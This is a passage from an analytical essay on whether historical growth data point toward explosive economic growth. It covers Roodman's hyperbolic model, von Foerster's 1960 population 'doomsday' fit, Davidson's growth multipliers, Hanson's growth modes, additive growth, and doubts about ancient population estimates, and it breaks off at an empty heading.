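Physical limits mean that steady growth can't continue forever. MacAskill's calculation in the previous section showed that it could last less than 10,000 years, and Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* lowers the limit to roughly 8,200. After that long at 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. A high estimate of the number of atoms in our galaxy is 5.4 × 10^69, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time without going far faster than light.

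Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who objected that people can become better off through creativity, without using more and more material. The readers are right that GWP measures value, not weight, but it is hard to see how a single atom could provide several times the value of everything the world now produces in a year. Karnofsky doesn't call this unimaginable, but he thinks it would take a transformation far beyond anything in human history, and that growth is much more likely to run out of new ideas and resources first.

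Energy use would reach its limits much sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use on Earth kept growing at its historical pace, in a little over 400 years waste heat would make the surface hot enough to boil water, whatever the energy source. Output can grow faster than energy use as machines become more efficient, but efficiency has limits too.

These calculations refute the view that growth of a few per cent a year is the natural state of an economy. Growth at this rate has lasted about two of the 120 centuries since farming began, and it can last at most about 80 more centuries. But the calculations are little help in predicting growth before 2100. If steady growth is equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance that it ends by 2100 is about 0.9%. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse as possible endings alongside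 explosion, so the chance of an explosion by 2100, judged from the physical limit alone, is lower still. The limit doesn't rule out an explosion either, because an economy growing at 30% a year would take about 620 years to reach it.

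## History as accelerating growth

Counting accelerations by doublings of output makes sense if growth depends on the size of the economy. In the simplest version of this idea, growth speeds up smoothly as output rises, following a single equation with no separate accelerations.

### A growth rate that depends on size

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth responds to size. When B is 0, y^B equals 1 at any size, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. When B is above 0, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so growth accelerates. When B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, as in the first section's example, where all the doublings fit into 2,000 years.

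With any B above 0, output becomes infinite at a definite date. To find it, call the current growth rate g. Because g is proportional to y^B, it grows B times as fast as y does, at a rate of B × g. The quantity 1/g shrinks at that same rate, so each year it falls by B × g × 1/g, which is just B. When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite. So:

years until infinite output = 1 / (B × g)

Suppose B is 0.55 and the growth rate g is now 3% a year. Then 1/g is 33.3 and falls by 0.55 a year, so it reaches zero in about 61 years. Growth reaches 30% after about 55 years, when 1/g has fallen by 30 to 3.3.

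| Years from now | Annual growth | Output (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 45 | 12% | 12 |
| 55 | 30% | 66 |
| 61 | infinite | infinite |

The time until output becomes infinite is inversely proportional to both B and the starting growth rate. If B is 1 and growth starts at 3%, it takes 33 years. It takes twice as long if growth starts at 1.5%, and 333 years if growth starts at 3% but B is 0.1.

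The equation also implies that output is a fixed power of the time left before the end date. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and years remaining. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, draws this graph for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with 2047 as the end date. The points lie close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. The graph makes the equation look somewhat better than it should, because Roodman got the end date by fitting a version of the same equation to the same figures.

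### The population forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the equation to world population. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser because its members compete for food, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature. Larger coalitions may be more effective, so the growth rate could rise with population.

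"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had an exponent B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error was only about 7%. The fitted population becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, which corresponds to the date in the title.

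The exact day in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was a joke, as was the remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be squeezed to death. The fit was serious, and the paper used it to argue for smaller families. It calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own error at about ten years, since the date lay only 4% beyond the end of its data.

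The date on which the fitted formula predicted an infinite population passed last month, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, not far above the true figure of about 6 billion, but 10.9 billion for 2010 and over 200 billion for the start of 2026. Roodman reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as people in richer societies chose to have fewer children.

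The data showed little sign of this beforehand. The formula implies growth of about 1.7% for 1968, so population was growing faster than predicted just before it began to fall behind the curve. The formula had fit two thousand years of data closely, but that fit could not show that the link between prosperity and family size was about to change. Any forecast that extends a curve without accounting for its causes could fail in the same way.

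### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. He argued that any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough, which only one farmer can use at a time. If everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast.

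Better technology raises output. While most people lived near subsistence, extra output fed more people, so population grew in step with technology. Together, these steps make population growth rise with population. In the simplest version, B equals 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. According to Roodman, one of Kremer's main estimates of B was 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.11. Kremer also compared regions that had been cut off from each other, which a later section discusses.

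The same reasoning applies to output. In an example from Roodman, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. A generation later it has two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output even with the old technology, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling all four inputs raises output to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation. If technology had stayed the same, output would have doubled each generation.

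### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve has no room for the Black Death or the fall of Rome. Kremer's statistical method did allow for random errors, but it added them to each measured growth rate separately. Roodman objects that this ignores how a shock in one period changes growth in later ones. To include this, he borrowed mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, which move unpredictably from moment to moment. In rough form, his 2020 model is:

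growth rate = s × y^B + constant + random shock

The constant covers steady gains or losses that don't depend on size, such as equipment wearing out and knowledge being forgotten. Random shocks arrive at every moment, each independent of those before it. Their effects last because they change output, and the first term depends on output. With B at 0.55, a plague that halves output also cuts the first term by about a third. Similarly, a lucky early invention brings later ones forward.

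The model's four unknowns are s, B, the constant and the typical size of the shocks. Given values for all four, the model produces a probability distribution for each GWP figure based on the one before it. Starting from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, for example, it gives the probability of the recorded figure for 5000 BCE, and from there the probability of the next. Roodman uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the four values that make the whole recorded series most probable. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are less certain. After 1950 he prefers to use one figure per decade, since short-term fluctuations in annual data could make B look too low.

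Roodman used the fitted model to simulate 10,000 alternative histories, starting from the GWP of 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. The timing of explosive growth varies enormously across histories. In a smaller set of 20, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE.

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual GWP in 2019, the median year of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman also tried other versions of the data:

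| GWP data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred, with the earliest figures cut by 63% and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with the earliest figures raised 2.7-fold and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

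If the equation is right, even large errors in the ancient figures move the date by only a few years. The choice between annual data and data at ten-year intervals since 1950 matters more.

The model fits output per person much worse than total output. Roodman fitted it to world output per person and to income per person in France, which he used as a proxy for the frontier because its records go back so far. In both cases the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. The good fit to total output is therefore little evidence about whether living standards follow the same law.

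### What a chance of 1 in 10^69 measures

In the preferred model, starting from GWP in 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 10^-69. That would happen only if enough bad shocks shrank the simulated economy to a size where steady losses outweighed growth, after which it would dwindle away. The 2019 economy was so far above that size that shocks like those of the past would almost never shrink it that much.

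The calculation assumes that the equation is true and that the four fitted numbers are exactly right. Roodman allows for errors in those numbers when he simulates GWP from 2019 onward, but notes that these simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, which is the source of most of the doubt. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the equation will hold from now on, and gives an explosion a 50% chance if it doesn't, the chance of no explosion is about 5%, whether the model's own figure is 10^-69 or 10^-6. Even 90% is far more confidence than the population forecast of 1960 justifies.

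The estimated chance that the economy never takes off also depends on where the data begin. With the preferred data and a start in 10,000 BCE, it is practically zero. When Roodman fits the same equation to data from 1 million BCE, including the annual figures after 1950, the estimated chance as of 1 million BCE is 98%.

Neither the 10^-69 figure nor the previous section's 1 in 10^137 can serve as a prior, because neither accounts for the possibility that its model is wrong.

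### Growth of 7% that never came

This model is probably wrong about the present. Davidson calculates that its median prediction for growth in 2019 is 7.1%, but world growth was around 3% then and still is.

The error comes from how the model handles slow growth. GWP is far larger than it was in the middle of the twentieth century, so the model predicts far higher growth too. When growth falls short, the model can only treat the shortfall as the result of bad shocks. Since each shock in the model is independent of the last, even decades of slow growth are no reason to expect slow growth next year. In reality, growth rates in neighbouring periods tend to be similar (serial correlation).

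Roodman found the problem in his own tests. He refitted the model to the data before each observation and checked where the next figure fell in the predicted range. All four figures since 1990 came out low. They should have been scattered across the range if the model were correct. (The model makes the opposite error for the nineteenth century, starting in 1820, which matters for a later section.)

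With 7.1% growth in 2019 and B at 0.55, the formula for the time left gives about 26 years until output becomes infinite, in 2045, close to the model's median of 2047. With 3% growth in 2019, output becomes infinite in 2080. Assuming growth that hasn't happened therefore cuts the time left by more than half.

The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman used only the data up to 2000, the median year of infinite output was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data made it 16 years later. With DeLong's GWP series, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022. The forecast has receded almost as fast as time has passed, as one would expect if the equation had stopped describing the economy. A long but temporary slowdown could have the same effect, and two decades are too short to rule that out.

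### Starting from actual growth

Davidson tried to repair the model while keeping the idea that growth tends to rise with output. His growth-multiplier model, whose weights for old data the previous section used to count doublings, works like this:

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor, for instance 1.6.
2. Find the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by the one before. The result is a growth multiplier.
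4. Start from the current growth rate, pick a past multiplier at random, and multiply the two to get growth in the next period.
5. Work out how long GWP will take to grow 1.6-fold at that rate, then repeat.

At 3% growth, a period lasts about 16 years. If the multiplier is 1.3, growth in the next period is 3.9% and the period lasts about 12 years. If it is 0.8, growth falls to 2.4% and the period lasts about 20 years. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average for each doubling of GWP, close to the 46% that a B of 0.55 implies. A slow period now lowers the starting point for every later one, so growth doesn't jump back to 7%.

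This change alone delays the median year of 30% growth by about 40 years, from 2043 to the early 2080s. The delay ranges from roughly 30 to 50 years depending on the period length. Davidson also gives older data less weight, which adds another ten years. His preferred version gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Growth has stayed near 3% since he ran the model in 2021, so running it again now would probably give somewhat later dates.

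Davidson thinks Roodman's model is too aggressive because it makes a slow period irrelevant to later growth, and that his own overcorrects by making the effect permanent. Something in between seems more realistic, with growth drifting back towards the long-run trend. Davidson also concedes that choices such as the 1.6 are arbitrary.

The weight on old data matters more. If it falls by 20% for each halving of GWP, instead of 10%, the delay from discounting rises from 10 years to 46, and at 30% it is 190 years. Davidson considers discounts of 20% or more unreasonable for a forecast over many decades, because they make the last 50 years overwhelmingly important. But anyone who believes that growth stopped depending on the size of the economy around 1960 would want to give those years most of the weight. The multipliers come from a past in which growth usually rose with output, and the model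 relies on this still being true, which Davidson doesn't fully believe. He points out that the repair doesn't address one likely cause of the slowdown, which is that more output no longer leads to more people.

### The objection that output can't be infinite

Some readers will want to reject the equation because it leads to an impossible result. The economist Robert Solow, whose own model produces steady growth, joked that he could accept that a quantity might eventually pass any limit, but not that it would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

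The usual reply is that a model can be accurate within one range and fail outside it. Steady growth also hits physical limits eventually, but few people think this makes the assumption of steady growth useless for forecasting the next decade. The 1960 population formula also fails when extended backwards. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula still matched 2,000 years of population estimates to within about 7%.

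Roodman suggests that the equation leaves out several things that would matter as growth became extreme. In the equation, every improvement spreads instantly, but real inventions take time to build and adopt. These delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also leaves out how people would change their saving and investment as the world changed.

Natural resources could have a more drastic effect. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, including a stock of resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as output grows. Growth accelerates much as before until the economy uses up its resources, and then output collapses towards zero. The simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not reach infinity and could collapse instead.

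To produce explosive growth, the equation would only have to hold until growth reaches 30%, not until output becomes infinite. In the worked example, that happens when output is 66 times today's level, about six years before the infinite end point. Such an economy would be huge, but well short of the physical limits in the previous section.

It is much harder to know whether it will, because the equation doesn't show where it stops applying. World population stopped following its curve when there were fewer than 4 billion people, long before it neared any physical limit. World output may have stopped following its own curve at about the same time.

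## History as a sequence of growth modes

World growth has stayed near 3% for decades, which fits poorly with an equation in which growth rises with output. This steadiness is easier to explain if history consists of long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built a model on this idea in the late 1990s. He counts three growth modes in human history (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own typical growth rate.

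### Two million years of estimates

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. Earlier researchers had modelled population over very long spans, but Hanson was the first to model output, as Roodman notes in an Open Philanthropy article. Hanson's May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates, each expressed as the number of people that world output could have supported at subsistence.

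Most of them come from DeLong (1998), who inferred early output from population. DeLong also estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", and published a second series without the adjustment. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes the adjustment.

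For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The hunting mode therefore rests entirely on these two figures and a third, about 4 million for 10,000 BCE. They fit steady growth quite well, since population would have doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two dates and about every 250,000 years after that. But three points can't show how population changed between them, and the genetic study Hanson cites only failed to reject steady growth.

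### Adding exponentials together

The simplest version of the model treats the world economy as the sum of several smaller ones, each growing at a constant rate. Total growth still speeds up, because the faster-growing economies become a larger share of output. Suppose an old economy of 100 units doubles every 860 years, and a new one of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. Total output grows by only 0.13% a year at first, because the new economy is small. A century later the two are about equal in size, and total growth is about 2.3%. After another century the new economy produces 99% of output, and total growth is close to the new economy's own rate of 4.7%.

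As an example, a participant in the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggested that growth could change quite suddenly once farming overtakes foraging, because total food is the food people find plus the food they grow.

Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit. Their doubling times are 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a term he couldn't identify, and 15 for industry. The unidentified term is the largest from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson thought the fit needed it mainly because a simple sum can't produce a transition as slow as the industrial revolution.

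By Hanson's measure, the growth-mode model has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting curve of accelerating growth, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the growth-mode model because its four terms have eight adjustable parameters, while the curve has about three. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected more generally that if a model consists of a curve plus an unspecified error term, any curve will fit, even the Manhattan skyline.

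Roodman also points out that the sum, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different amounts of time to become visible. A process that doubles every 15 years would have been smaller then than it is today by a factor with about 40,000 digits, far too small to correspond to anything real. The terms make more sense as descriptions of each mode once it has begun, but that reading leaves the start of each mode unexplained.

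### Modes that replace or complement each other

Hanson prefers a version that joins the modes with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a formula economists often use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, this is the simple sum. In general, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is new^a / (old^a + new^a). The power therefore determines how abruptly growth passes from one mode to the other:

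| Power a | New mode's weight when it is a tenth the size of the old | When they are equal | When it is ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.094 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The top and bottom rows use Hanson's fitted powers for the farming and industrial transitions. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it mostly replaced it, and the change was sharp. Industry complemented farming, for instance by supplying better tools while better farming freed workers for factories, and the change was slow. With this flexibility, three modes fit slightly better than four did in the simple sum, using the same number of adjustable numbers:

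| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 | about 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 | about 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 | over 590 by 2000 |

For comparison, Hanson uses the growth of animal brains as the "previous mode" for hunting. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million.

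The fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, or 11.6% growth a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson observed a doubling time of roughly 15 years and explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long transition. In the fit, the weight of the industrial mode passes 10% around 1806 and doesn't pass 90% until around 2234.

We can use this to check the model against the years since Hanson fitted it. When two modes are equal, growth is midway between their rates, so growth around 2020 should have been a little under 6% a year and rising, but it was about 3%. DeLong's adjustment for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points a year if it continued, which still leaves a large gap. Like Roodman's model of accelerating growth, Hanson's preferred fit predicted a speed-up after 2000 that didn't happen. The simple sum, in which growth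 had already levelled off, matched these years better.

### From past transitions to the next one

Hanson then asks what would follow if another transition resembled the earlier ones. The calculation with the CES fit goes like this:

1. Assume that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Hunting lasted 8.9 and farming 7.6.
2. The industrial mode had already had 9.2 by 2000, so a new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.
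3. Assume that each mode is faster than the last by a similar factor, which has so far been about 150, 250 and 145.
4. Divide 6.3 years by each factor. The next doubling time is 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the later version that Cold Takes quotes, he concludes that the world economy could well change within a century to a mode with a doubling time of two weeks or less. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow by a factor of about 67 million in a year.

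The precision depends on the choice of fit. With the simple sum, the same procedure gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years, and possible dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post by Hanson (June 1998), gave a range of one month to four years. The result also depends on the starting point. Applying the speed-ups of farming and industry to today's actual doubling time of about 23 years, instead of 6.3, gives a next doubling time of five to eight weeks.

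These differences hardly matter for explosive growth, which needs only about a ninefold speed-up. All of Hanson's figures far exceed that except the four-year doubling time, which is growth of 19% a year.

Roodman observes that this approach leads to a singularity if extended, even though it is built from steady exponential growth. A mode with a doubling time of two weeks would complete eight doublings in 16 weeks. If the next mode were a hundred times faster, its eight doublings would take 27 hours, and the mode after that would last about 16 minutes. At that rate of speedup, infinitely many modes would fit into less than four months. Hanson expects growth to hit fundamental limits first, within a few decades at most, even if the next mode is fairly slow.

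### How many doublings the industrial mode has had

Hanson's dates depend on how many doublings the present mode has already gone through. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and says we seem "already overdue" for a transition. At 3% growth a year since then, industry's count is now almost 11.

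The simplest form of the rule gave dates that had already passed when Hanson worked them out, so "overdue" is a generous description. He also uses brain growth to estimate that the next transition will come by around 2075, since brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared. But fitting six more doublings into the 67 years after 2008 would require one every 11 years. At today's pace, they would take until about 2146.

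The count of doublings is uncertain. DeLong's fourfold adjustment accounts for two of the ten industrial doublings. The earlier count of GWP doublings gave about ten before 1820 and seven from then to 2019. On those figures, the industrial mode has had fewer doublings than the farming mode had when it ended, and would reach ten in about 2088 if growth stayed at 3%. The same rule can therefore put the next transition 50 years overdue or 60 years away, depending on which reconstruction of output one uses.

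### What two transitions can support

Hanson has two transitions within human history to generalise from. Their speed-ups, about 250 and 145, are similar, but two numbers can easily be close together by chance. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with unknown centre and width, the standard 95% range for the next speed-up runs from 0.9, a slight slowdown, to about 39,000.

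On these assumptions, the next transition still has about a 96% chance of clearing the ninefold speed-up that explosive growth requires, and most of the probability lies far above that threshold. The two cases are therefore reasonable evidence that another transition on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions would be explosive, but they provide much less evidence about whether or when one will happen.

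Even the 96% depends on boundaries that Hanson drew after seeing the data. Only enormous changes count as new modes, so it is no surprise that the listed changes are enormous. His simple-sum model splits the rise of industry into two steps, which sped up growth by factors of about 15 and 4. A fourfold speed-up today would raise growth to about 12 or 13% a year, which is extraordinary but well short of 30%.

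Hanson has tried to enlarge the sample by going further back. The *IEEE Spectrum* article suggests that an era defined by the growth of the universe may have preceded the era of brain growth. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, instead puts genome growth before brain growth and counts five transitions in all. These additions make the pattern longer but weaker as evidence about economies, because someone free to choose what to measure in each era can usually find something that grew steadily and more slowly than whatever came next.

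Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion about the method in Cold Takes. He sees no strong reason for the modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but thinks Hanson's projection is a reasonable guess at what to expect if they do follow one.

### What would start a new mode

The fitted equations don't produce new modes, so a modeler has to add a term by hand to get a fourth. Hanson suggests several causes outside the equations. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or people may discover new modes by luck, with the number of chances proportional to the size of the economy. Both ideas make transitions depend on scale, so a sequence of modes resembles accelerating growth more than it first appears to.

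The 2000 paper also looks for a part of the old economy that was already growing at the new pace. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers has doubled every ten years. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that the industrial mode is based on specialists sharing knowledge. If he is right, someone in 1750 could in principle have predicted the next mode, but only by knowing which of many fast-growing activities would take over the economy. Most such activities slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

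In a later blog post, he describes a new mode as a feedback loop that something had previously blocked. He warns against reading too much into any particular loop, because people can imagine millions of them but only about five have ever caused such a jump. His own candidate is machines that can replace almost all human workers. Factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, but people take decades to raise and train. This is a possible cause of the next transition, but the argument for it comes from growth theory and doesn't depend on the fit of the three modes.

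### A test against prehistory

Hanson can't test his forecast until the next transition comes or fails to come, so in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he looks for a test in the past. Many archaeologists used to believe in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson's model implies there was none, because it treats hunting as a single mode. If the model is right, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900.

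He cites a report on new archaeological work as support. Hunters in South Africa seem to have made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many artefacts typical of much later sites. Many archaeologists now suspect that apparent revolutions often just reflect gaps in the archaeological record.

The finds are weak support for Hanson's model because they concern what people could do, while the model is about how fast their numbers or output grew. We would also expect gradual change if growth had accelerated continuously, so the finds aren't evidence for modes over a smooth curve. One reader of Overcoming Bias added that Hanson should announce his tests before seeing the results.

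The prediction also conflicts with the model he published in 2000. In the blog post, the farming transition is about as smooth as the industrial one, but the published model gives farming a power of 2.4, which makes the transition sharp. In that model, growth was still less than twice the hunting rate until around 8000 BCE, and most of the change took place between about 6000 and 3700 BCE. If growth began to speed up 100,000 years ago, that is evidence against the fitted curve and in favour of a revised one.

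### Random phases, S-curves and ceilings

One can keep the idea of separate modes and give up the assumption that they follow a regular pattern. A model of random phases needs about five adjustable numbers:

- the average number of doublings in a phase
- the typical speed-up from one phase to the next
- how much that speed-up varies
- how much growth fluctuates from year to year
- how smooth the transitions are

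This model has fewer adjustable parameters than Hanson's, which has eight, and it gives probabilities where his method gives a short list of dates. In its simplest form, a phase is equally likely to end in any doubling, however many it has already been through, so no transition can be overdue. If phases last 8.25 doublings on average, as hunting and farming did in Hanson's fit, the chance of a new one before 2100 at today's growth rate is about 32%. That is close to the 31% from the earlier count by doublings because both calculations use much the same two events. The model predicts that another transition will come eventually, but only because it is built on the assumption that there is always another phase.

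Growth within each era may also follow an S-curve, in which a breakthrough brings rapid improvement that later levels off. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant argued that most industries develop this way, and that a few exceptionally large S-curves could account for most of history. Another replied that semiconductors, farming and manufacturing have all improved fairly continuously for decades or longer. The S-curve model allows for another jump but doesn't predict one. It does predict that growth should slow between jumps, as the last breakthrough runs out. The slowdown in rich countries over the past two decades fits this better than it fits Hanson's constant rates.

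A related idea is that each way of life sets a rough limit on how fast an economy can grow. Foragers depend on wild food, farmers on land and muscle power, and industrial economies on workers who take about two decades to raise. Growth would rise towards the limit and stay there until something removed that limit. This idea is also compatible with another jump, but we can't determine whether today's limit is removable without knowing what it is, and we can't learn that from past growth rates alone.

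### Additive growth with rare breaks

The economists mentioned earlier who think productivity grows by the same amount each year doubt that growth within an era is exponential. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after 50 years, and its growth rate falls from 2% to 1%. If it grew at a constant 2% a year, it would reach 269 in the same time.

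Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, reports that a statistical comparison favours growth by constant amounts over growth by constant percentages, even when it starts from a low prior for constant amounts. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion and add that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. They claim strong evidence across countries and periods, but in a working-paper version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with additive growth.

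Productivity can't always have risen by the same amount each year, because tracing those gains back would soon put it below zero. Philippon argues that the yearly gain has increased on rare occasions, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, connects the 1930 increase with the electrification of factories and the 1830 increase with the railways. The 1650 increase is harder to explain. It may reflect the spread of cottage industry, or extra hours of work that the calculation misses.

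Philippon briefly suggests that breaks come at random, with a probability of about 0.5–1% each year. That would make the chance of another by 2100 between 31% and 52%. The Roots of Progress finds this unsatisfying because a fixed yearly chance doesn't explain why growth has sped up so much over the long run.

Additive growth therefore allows another change, and if breaks arrive randomly, as Philippon models them, one is fairly likely this century. But such a break is much smaller than a new mode in Hanson's sense. The break around 1930 came in the middle of the 150 years in which US income per person stayed close to its 2% growth trend. Another of that size might only keep growth from slowing.

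## Whether the historical data can tell the two apart

In both readings of history, growth was very slow before farming and much faster after 1800. They differ on whether it sped up between the spread of farming and about 1500. By the earlier count, GWP doubled about eight times between 3000 BCE and 1820, about six of them before 1500. If growth depends on the size of the economy and B is 0.55, those six doublings should have made growth about ten times as fast, whereas the rate should hardly have changed if farming was a single growth mode.

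A tenfold difference would be easy to see in good data, but for most of this period nobody measured output and few governments counted their people.

### How the ancient figures came about

Most long-run population figures go back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, published in 1978 by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how they made their estimates. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, their evidence was one count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet the atlas gives the country's population back to 400 BCE. They admitted having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages.

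Guinnane finds that the historical population estimates were sometimes worked backwards from a country's first census. They also relied on judgments about how many people a given kind of economy could support, and used the same growth rate for places considered similar. In the estimates for 35% of countries, population grows by the same figure between the years 1 and 1000.

McEvedy and Jones also seem to have assumed that world population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They defended their total for the year 1, about 100 million below their total for 1000, partly because it fitted an exponential curve better. A low figure for the year 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it, so their attempt to fit a steady curve may have made growth appear to speed up.

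The economist Angus Maddison, who estimated past incomes, later relied heavily on the atlas's guesses for the years before 1500. HYDE, a historical database that supplies figures for climate models, also draws on them.

| Series | Population before 1500 | Income per person before 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | McEvedy and Jones, back to 10,000 BCE | Usually assumed constant |
| DeLong | Kremer | Inferred from population growth |
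| Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | Maddison's own estimates |
| Roodman | McEvedy and Jones, back to 10,000 BCE | Maddison, with gaps filled in |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and others | None |

According to Roodman, estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. DeLong writes in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) that it wouldn't have mattered which authority he had chosen, except around 5000 BCE, when one estimate differs from the rest by a factor of about eight. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

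Incomes are even harder to estimate. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice, DeLong's and Maddison's. DeLong noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures back to a million BCE. This method automatically assigns higher incomes to periods of faster population growth, so any acceleration in population becomes a larger one in GWP.

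The two series differ on when incomes rose. In DeLong's, income per person rises from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, then barely changes until 1500. In Maddison's later estimates, it slips from $467 to $453 by 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. Roodman prefers Maddison's figures and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls slightly after the Black Death in his series, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose.

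### Garfinkel's test

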